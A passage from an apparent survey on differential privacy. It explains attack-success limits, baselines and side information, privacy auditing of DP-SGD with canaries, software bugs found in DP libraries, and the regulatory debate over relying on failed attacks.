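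For example, suppose the eight images show four different digits, two images of each, and the noise makes any two images as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ = 1. For a baseline of one in eight, the formula limits the attacker's success rate to 44%. An attacker who knows the digit only has to choose between two images and succeeds 69% of the time.

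This criticism is correct about anyone who pairs a well-informed attacker with an ignorant attacker's baseline, but it does not refute the unified limit, because the proof by Kulynych and colleagues includes the attacker's side information in the prior. Once the attacker knows the digit, two candidates remain, the baseline is 50% and the limit is 84%. The same argument works for any side information. If the limit is applied separately for each thing the attacker might know and the results are averaged, the concavity of 1 − f gives a valid limit at the average of those baselines.

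In the extreme case, the attacker knows the whole record and wants to learn only whether it is in the data. The attacker can always "reconstruct" the record by copying it, so the limit on reconstruction success is 100%, which is useless. To limit membership inference, a data holder has to use the trade-off function itself.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also object to judging risk by raw success. Their attack predicts a person's race or ethnicity from public characteristics, with a model trained on other people's records. It uses no release from the target's data, yet it succeeded 81% of the time on a census dataset and 73% on Texas hospital records. Judged by raw success, this would be a serious leak. Kulynych and colleagues report the gain over a baseline for the same reason, but that gain is close to zero here only if the baseline predicts as well as the model.

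The proposed replacement, reconstruction advantage, avoids the need to find the best blind guess. It runs the same attack, with the same side information about Elif, on two releases:

$$P[\text{right about Elif} \mid \text{her record in the data}] - P[\text{right about Elif} \mid \text{a random person's record instead}].$$

For the prediction attack, the two terms are equal, so the advantage is zero. Under differential privacy, the advantage is at most the largest difference between the true and false positive rates that any membership test can achieve, multiplied by the probability that two random people have different records. This bound holds whatever side information the attacker has.

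Randomized response shows how the two kinds of gain differ. Suppose 10% of people have HIV and the attacker believes every answer given with the 3/4 spinner. The attacker is right about Elif 75% of the time. With a random person's answer instead of hers, the attacker would be right about her 66% of the time, so the advantage is 9 points. This equals the limit, because the chance of answering yes differs by 50 points between people with and without HIV, and two random people have different statuses 18% of the time. The same release gives no gain over the best blind guess.

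Reconstruction advantage thus compares results with and without Elif's answer, so it shows an effect that the comparison with a blind guess does not. But an attacker who only wants to guess correctly would not use the attack that produces those 9 points.

When the data holder knows what side information to expect, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give an exact formula for the attacker's largest possible advantage and an attack that achieves it. For ten equally likely values, ε = 1 and no side information, the advantage is at most 13 percentage points, compared with 42 if the attacker may know anything. Without side information, the old and new measures can agree closely. For example, both limit the advantage to 8.2 points for normal noise with μ = 1 and 100 equally likely values.

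### Attackers who know less

All these limits assume that the attacker knows every record except the target's. In *ATTAXONOMY*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) consider this attacker far too strong to guide the choice of ε in many settings. They classify attacks by what the attacker knows and wants, and apply the scheme to a birth dataset that Israel's Ministry of Health released with differential privacy. They also extend reconstruction robustness to an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data.

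The simplest way to cover weaker attackers is to reuse the limit for the strong attacker. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the limit from Kulynych and colleagues also holds for an attacker who sees only the output. The argument requires the target's record to be independent of the others, so it does not cover cases like Elif's household and the contagious disease.

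If the records are independent, an attacker who lacks even one detail may do much worse than the limit. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) studies attackers who must estimate some of the information that the optimal test assumes is known. Suppose the hospital publishes a number with normal noise and μ = 1, and the attacker knows how far Elif's record would move it but not whether up or down. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker detects her 5.8% of the time, compared with 9.2% if the direction were known. If the release has 100 noisy numbers and the attacker knows only the overall size of her effect, the detection rate falls to 1.2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

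The reduction is largest when the noise is already strong, so it helps least where the guarantee is weak. It also disappears once someone learns the missing detail. The paper therefore recommends that data holders publish such figures only alongside the worst-case guarantee.

### Choosing the baseline

The unified limit requires a baseline, and the choice can make the same release look safe or dangerous. Kulynych and colleagues describe two typical attackers. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular and guesses from population figures, while a "journalist" first looks up the target's public details. Suppose the most common occupation accounts for 1% of the population but 10% of people with Elif's age, district and education. With μ = 1, the marketer succeeds at most 9% of the time and the journalist at most 39%, so an agency that considered only marketers would understate the risk from a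 journalist about fourfold.

A baseline that is too high, because the attacker is assumed to be very well informed, can also make a release look safer than it is if the agency reports only the gain. For μ = 1, the largest gain the guarantee permits shrinks once the baseline passes 31%, and it is under 9 percentage points at a baseline of 90%. If the agency reports only the success rate, the release looks safer when the attacker is assumed to know little.

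The baseline also has to follow the same rules as the attack. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) makes this point about tests that limit the attacker to a set of permitted answers. If there are eight permitted answers, the fair comparison is a blind guess from those eight. Otherwise, a high success rate may reflect the design of the test more than any leak.

If a data holder publishes the limit for every baseline, readers can look up the limit for the attacker that concerns them. A data holder who wants a single figure can use the largest gain over all baselines, which is 38 percentage points for μ = 1 and 52 for the state-level census release. Kulynych and colleagues recommend this figure for high-risk cases, such as models that anyone can download.

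## What a successful attack proves and what a failed one does not

If a mechanism is differentially private with a given ε and δ, those values limit how successful any attack on it can be. An attack that exceeds the limit shows that the mechanism lacks the guarantee. An auditor attacks a mechanism and calculates the smallest ε that could have allowed the attack to succeed as often as it did. This is a lower bound on the true ε, while the mechanism's privacy proof gives an upper bound.

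### How an audit works

1. Choose a dataset and one extra record, the canary, that should be easy to detect.
2. Run the mechanism many times on the dataset with the canary and as many times without it.
3. After each run, use the attack to declare the canary present or absent.
4. Calculate the true positive rate (TPR) from the runs with the canary and the false positive rate (FPR) from the runs without it.
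5. To allow for chance, replace the TPR with a lower confidence limit and the FPR with an upper one.
6. Put both limits into the formula below.

The TPR can be at most e^ε times the FPR, plus δ. Solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose the hospital claims that its software adds enough noise for ε = 1, with a negligible δ. An auditor runs the software 1,000 times with Elif's record and 1,000 times without it. The attack classifies her as present in 300 of the runs with her record and in 10 of those without it. The raw TPR is 30% and the raw FPR is 1%, which gives ε ≥ ln 30, or about 3.4. The usual Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower limit of 27.2% for the TPR and an upper limit of 1.8% for the FPR. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so with 95% confidence ε is at least 2.7.

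The hospital's claim is therefore almost certainly false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) states the general rule that a lower limit above the claimed ε is evidence of a violation. If the hospital had claimed ε = 8, the same 300 hits and 10 false alarms would have been consistent with the claim, and the true value could be anywhere between 2.7 and 8.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies the formula to "absent" verdicts, using the true and false negative rates, and takes the larger of the two results. For the hospital, the true negative rate is 99% and the false negative rate is 70%, which gives only about 0.35. The negative rates are more useful for attacks that recognise outsiders better than members, as the simple loss test did on photographs.

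An auditor who tries many decision thresholds and reports the best one will overstate ε, because some thresholds do well by luck. Choosing the threshold on one set of runs and measuring the error rates on another avoids this, but many published audits skip this step.

The number of runs also limits the ε an audit can certify. With 1,000 runs each way, a perfect attack would score 1,000 hits and no false alarms. But an attack with an FPR of 0.37% would also produce no false alarms in 1,000 runs 2.5% of the time, so the confidence limits would be 99.6% for the TPR and 0.37% for the FPR, which gives a lower bound on ε of 5.6. An audit of this size cannot certify a higher ε, even if the mechanism publishes the whole dataset. Certifying ε = 8 would take about 11,000 runs each way with a perfect attack.

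### Auditing neural networks

Researchers have mostly audited DP-SGD, the standard method of training neural networks with differential privacy. Ordinary training takes many small steps. Each step picks a random batch of records, computes how the model's parameters should change to fit each record better (the record's gradient), and changes them by the average. DP-SGD shortens any gradient above a fixed length and adds normally distributed noise to the total, so no single record can change the model much.

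The privacy proof combines the losses from all the steps. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) recount in *Adversary Instantiation* that adding up the ε values gives totals above 10,000 for accurate networks, while better accounting brought the figure for the same algorithm below 10. Many researchers expected the true value to be lower still, which would let developers add less noise than the proof seemed to require.

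In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) found lower limits on ε by planting records in the training data. Earlier attacks had used records with very large gradients, which DP-SGD shortens. They instead looked for the direction in which the data varied least, where even a small change stood out. When they planted k copies of a record, they divided the resulting limit by k. Their lower limits were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods, and within about a factor of ten of the proved values.

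A year later, Nasr, Song and colleagues trained models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a proved ε of 2, and tested increasingly powerful attackers. The strongest one chose the whole dataset, inserted gradients of its own design and saw the model after every step. The ε measured with this attack matched the proved one, so nobody can prove a smaller ε for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker attacker. The measured ε was much lower for an attacker who saw only the finished model, which is all that most developers publish.

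These audits required thousands of training runs. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got by with two, because each training step adds fresh noise and so supplies its own observation. They also used the fact that the noise is normal. The basic formula assumes nothing about the mechanism, so an auditor has to observe very rare events to find a large ε. If the noise is normal, common events are enough to determine μ, the largest effect of one record divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

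$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{TPR}).$$

Applying this formula to the confidence limits from the hospital's audit gives a μ of about 1.48, which corresponds to an ε of about 7 at a δ of 0.00001. The basic formula gives an ε of 2.7. Using the normal curve, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues obtained a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, whereas the basic formula needed 100 million. The gain depends on the noise being normally distributed, which a software fault could prevent.

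Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, test many canaries in a single training run. They toss a coin to decide whether to include each canary, then guess the result of each toss after training. If δ is zero, the chance of getting k or more guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, ε is at least 1.16 with 95% confidence. Researchers had pooled many records from one model before, but without a proof that this was valid.

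Audits that use a single run miss some leaks. Suppose a mechanism publishes exactly how many of 1,000 canaries it received. An ordinary audit that adds or removes one canary detects the change every time, so the mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. A single-run audit instead tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it. The total reveals almost nothing about any one toss, and the best guesses are right only about 51% of the time. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports that single-run auditing does not give a tight result even for normal noise.

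In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) returned to the attacker who sees only the finished model. They chose the model's starting parameters to make the canary as easy to detect as possible. The proof still applies because it holds for any starting parameters.

| Audit | What the attacker sees | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
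| Nasr, Song and colleagues, MNIST | every step, with a free choice of data and gradients | 2 | about 2 |
| Steinke and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one run | every step | 4 | at least 1.8 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 1,000 records | finished model | 10 | 7.21 (MNIST), 6.95 (CIFAR-10) |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, full datasets | finished model | 10 | 6.48 (MNIST), 4.96 (CIFAR-10) |

### Why measured and proved values differ

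An ε of 10 allows the odds to grow by a factor of 22,026, while an ε of 4.96 allows a factor of only 143. *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Hafner and Sun, 2024) suggests that such gaps may arise because the simulated attacker is too weak or because the proof overstates the loss. An audit alone cannot show which reason applies, and finding out requires a better attack or a better proof.

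*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the measured ε can fall below the proved ε. The researchers added a filter to DP-SGD that periodically scores the training records, for example by the length of their gradients, and drops the highest-scoring ones from the rest of training. Each score depends only on the record and the noisy model, so two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, and the proved ε does not change. The canaries that auditors plant are usually mislabelled or odd images, the kind of record the filter removes. Against published attacks on the finished model, the measured ε fell to about zero, with a negligible loss of accuracy. It also fell for canaries that the researchers had designed to get past the filter.

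Modi and colleagues leave open whether the true ε is now far below the proved one or whether auditors need better tests. They call the measured value a "moving target", since new attacks can raise it but not lower it. One reason to suspect the tests is that the filter removes whatever looks unusual. Auditors therefore need a canary that looks ordinary and still leaves a trace, and until now they have had little reason to look for one. The filter may also remove real people's unusual records, though Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when minority groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

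### Errors in software

Audits give their clearest results when the privacy loss they measure exceeds the proved limit, because then either the proof or the software must be wrong. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues found bugs in training code this way that earlier audits had missed. But a black-box audit does not locate the error, and it may need an impractical number of runs for a long program.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, look inside the program instead. They run it on one dataset and record every noisy output. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset, but force it to reuse the recorded outputs and the same random numbers. Anything else that differs between the two runs must depend on private data. They also check whether the numbers about to receive noise differ by more than the declared sensitivity. In 12 open-source libraries they found 13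 violations, including these:

- Diffprivlib's linear regression calculated the sensitivity from the lower end of a column's range alone. For a column running from 0 to 100, this can give a sensitivity of zero, and so no noise.
- SmartNoise cut off extreme values before computing a covariance, then used the original values anyway.
- The MOSTLY AI engine ran two noisy procedures on the same column and counted the privacy cost of only one, so the true ε could be twice the reported one.
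- Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records in its calculations, although the type of guarantee it offered treats that number as private.

The 13 errors that Cebere and colleagues found differ greatly in seriousness. Missing noise can expose a value completely, whereas disclosing the size of a large training set reveals very little about anyone. They stopped at the first bug in each program, so 13 is a minimum. They found no violations in several other libraries, including OpenDP and TensorFlow Privacy, but emphasise that this does not prove those libraries correct. A bug may appear only with unusual data or very rarely. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

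An attack can also expose a flaw in the software without measuring the danger to real people. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, so a leak involving an unrealistic canary is enough to refute it, even though the hospital's patients may have nothing like that canary in their records.

### Known attacks fail, so the release is safe

Many data holders have no proof to test and rely on attacks alone. Their reasoning is that the known attacks fail on a release, and therefore it is safe to publish. This conclusion follows only if several premises hold:

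1. The testers ran the attacks competently and often enough to notice a success.
2. Nobody will find a much better attack.
3. The tests covered the people most at risk.
4. Real attackers will know no more than the simulated ones, even after later releases.
5. The tests measured attacks rather than a substitute for them.

Jagielski and colleagues trained a model with shortened gradients but no noise, so it had no finite ε. A standard attack, which plants images with a small added pattern and a false label in the training data, gave a lower limit on ε of at most 0.11. The attack works poorly against shortened gradients, so the low limit here is not evidence that the model was well protected.

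Stronger attacks have repeatedly found leakage that earlier ones missed. LiRA, for example, identified members at low false positive rates where the simple loss test had found none. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences that had no proofs but had done well in their inventors' evaluations. They used stronger attacks adapted to each defence and measured leakage for the most vulnerable records. The original evaluations had understated this leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five performed as well as a well-tuned DP-SGD with too little noise for a meaningful guarantee.

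Stronger attacks do not always find much. Hayes and colleagues trained thousands of language models to attack others like them, but had only modest success. A failed attack is better evidence of protection if the same attack succeeds on a comparable unprotected release, because that shows the testers ran it properly. A result close to the proved limit on attack success also suggests that the attack was strong.

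Average results can hide the few people who are exposed. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines tested generators of synthetic data and found that attacks were much more successful when they chose targets to suit the generator. Some generators, for example, take the list of possible output values from the real data. If the hospital's synthetic table includes a patient aged 109, an attacker who knows the only 109-year-old in the district learns that she was a patient. An evaluation of randomly chosen patients would almost certainly miss her. Who is at risk also depends on the method. Golob and colleagues found that differentially private generators spread the risk evenly, unlike diffusion models and cell suppression.

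Failed attacks on separate releases are also weak evidence that the releases are safe together. Suppose the hospital publishes its exact HIV count every evening. An attacker who knows nothing about the other patients gains little from any one of these counts. But if Elif was the only person admitted on Tuesday and nobody left, the difference between Monday's and Tuesday's counts reveals her status. If the counts were released with differential privacy, the sum of their ε values would limit the disclosure from both together. No comparable rule exists for two failed attacks, so the hospital would have to test every combination, including combinations with other organisations' data. Haney and colleagues point out that regular releases also make later attacks easier, because attackers can learn from older releases what the data usually look like.

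Some data holders measure how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones instead of running attacks. They typically compute the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one and treat larger distances as safer. Such scores can miss obvious leaks. If a generator copied every record and added ten years to each age, no synthetic record would match a real one, but anyone who noticed the shift could learn every diagnosis. Golob and colleagues cite work by Ganev and De Cristofaro showing that the similarity scores vendors advertise badly understate the risk. Haney and colleagues ran successful attacks on every combination of dataset and generator they tried, including the many that open-source tools, at their default settings, had classed as safe.

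Haney and colleagues also found that no single attack worked best everywhere, and that an expert working by hand would probably outperform an automated set of attacks. They conclude that a low score is hard to interpret, because the generator may be safe or the measurement may be poor.

### The case for relying on measured risk

Critics of differential privacy can accept all this and still argue that attacks give a better picture of real danger than proofs do. Domingo-Ferrer points out that a trained model is not a published dataset, and that an attacker has to work to learn anything from it. He cites a review, which he co-wrote, that set four requirements for a convincing membership attack:

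- The model must not fit its training data too closely.
- The model must be accurate enough to compete with others.
- The attack must identify members reliably.
- The attack must be affordable.

None of the many attacks in the review met all four criteria. In his view, reconstruction has a further weakness, because an attacker who produces a plausible face or record usually cannot check whether it was in the training data, while researchers can compare it with the original. Attacks that work backwards from gradients need access to them, which outsiders get mainly in federated learning, where many participants train a model jointly and exchange updates.

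Domingo-Ferrer weighs these doubtful dangers against a definite loss of accuracy. With a meaningful ε, differential privacy can lower a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Modi and colleagues quote figures that support him. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy with a proved ε of about 1 was 60%, compared with more than 99% without differential privacy, and exceeding 80% took an ε of about 8. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy may often be unnecessary and that Europe, with its strict rules, would benefit most from recognising this.

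The large values of ε used in practice strengthen the critics' case. A guarantee with ε = 8 lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of nearly 3,000. That is enough to raise a 1% suspicion to 97%, or to detect 30% of members with one false alarm in 10,000. Developers who consider such models safe must be relying on something other than the guarantee. Nasr, Song and colleagues reported in 2021 that some researchers were already defending essentially empty guarantees because they hoped for much better protection in practice. One group had argued that a language model with ε = 100,000 might be safe. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, treats attacks as essential when ε is around 10. It also notes that training settings with the same ε and δ can leak very different amounts.

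The critics can therefore argue that, in practice, developers measure safety by running attacks whether they add noise or use protections that reduce accuracy less. On this view, if both approaches withstand the same attacks, the noise has only reduced accuracy.

### Replies to the critics

Domingo-Ferrer's four requirements are a reasonable test of whether an attack threatens good models in general. They are less suited to deciding whether a particular model is safe, because companies also deploy models that fit their training data too closely. He cites a study that found language models far more vulnerable on the smaller datasets used to adapt them after the main training. A hospital that adapts a general model to its own patients' notes would be using such a dataset.

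An attacker can also sometimes check a reconstruction without the original data. Someone who extracts a phone number from a language model can dial it, and an attacker can act on only the most reliable results, as with the reconstructed census records. Domingo-Ferrer's argument is stronger for images and ordinary prose, where a convincing fake looks much like a real record.

Most audits are meant to test whether a proof is tight and whether the software does what the proof assumes, and the strongest attacker is the right one for that. The criticism that auditors use contrived attackers is fair, though, if they present their results as estimates of everyday risk. Hafner and Sun found that the audits feasible on datasets with millions of records often assume an attacker who is unrealistic in many settings, and that more realistic tests need much more computation. They add that people who release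 synthetic tables rarely publish the generator, while most tests let the attacker use it or train a copy. A statistical office that needs to know its everyday risk may find neither kind of audit quite suitable.

The accuracy lost to differential privacy should be compared with the accuracy lost to other protections that withstand the same attacks. None of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues re-examined beat DP-SGD with little noise, and when Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared ways of hiding yes/no labels, group averages did not beat differentially private methods. Critics are right that a small ε reduces accuracy on images, but these results suggest that adding a little noise is often a better heuristic defence than the alternatives, even if its formal guarantee is ignored.

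A large ε also guarantees more than the factor of 3,000 implies, because that figure describes the worst mechanism and the full trade-off function usually gives a much lower limit. The guarantee extends to combined releases and future attacks, though only weakly when ε is this large.

The critics are nevertheless right that when a developer relies on ε = 8 and a set of failed attacks to claim strong protection against membership inference, the claim depends mostly on the attacks. All five premises then have to hold, just as they would for a model trained without noise. Jagielski and colleagues, who helped to start this line of research, did not propose to measure privacy by attack alone, because they considered it "hopeless" to anticipate all future attacks. They compared auditing to cryptanalysis, or trying to break codes, which shows designers where a code is weak and how much safety margin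 it has. Cryptographers trust a code more after experts have failed for years to break it, but most methods of protecting data have had far less scrutiny.

### Attacks as evidence for regulators

European data protection authorities use failed attacks as evidence. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about people from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. This assessment must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The board's list of evidence that an authority may examine includes tests of the model's resistance to membership and attribute inference, reconstruction and verbatim repetition of training data, as well as the developer's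 choice of data, training method and documentation.

This standard does not fully support either side of the dispute. Under it, a model is not anonymous merely because it is a model, a caution that Domingo-Ferrer objects to. But the standard covers only means reasonably likely to be used, which excludes some of the attackers in the strictest audits, such as one who inserts gradients of its own design. The board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and prescribes no baseline, so a developer could report the average success of a weak attack, while an authority could ask for the results on the most exposed people. Since attacks improve, a test that was adequate when the model was released may not be adequate later, and nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded.

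NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees (SP 800-226, 2025) start from the proof and arrange what an evaluator should check in a pyramid. ε and the privacy unit are at the top, ordinary security and data collection are at the bottom, and each level depends on those beneath it. A small ε therefore means little if the software is faulty or someone can steal the raw data. The violations that Cebere and colleagues found are failures of this kind, since the stated ε was correct in theory but the program did not achieve it.

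Through its Collaborative Research Cycle, the contest that Golob and colleagues won, NIST supports the use of attacks to test releases that have no proof of privacy. Golob and colleagues report that the contest's results inform policy at federal statistical agencies. They also report that hospitals and agencies are considering synthetic data as a way to satisfy US health privacy rules, which allow an expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small. Without a proof, the expert must judge that risk largely from attacks and from experience with similar data. The Census Bureau faces the same problem on a larger scale for 2030, because current policy rules out added noise. Attacks like its reconstruction of the 2010 tables will be among the few ways to find out whether coarser tables give enough protection.
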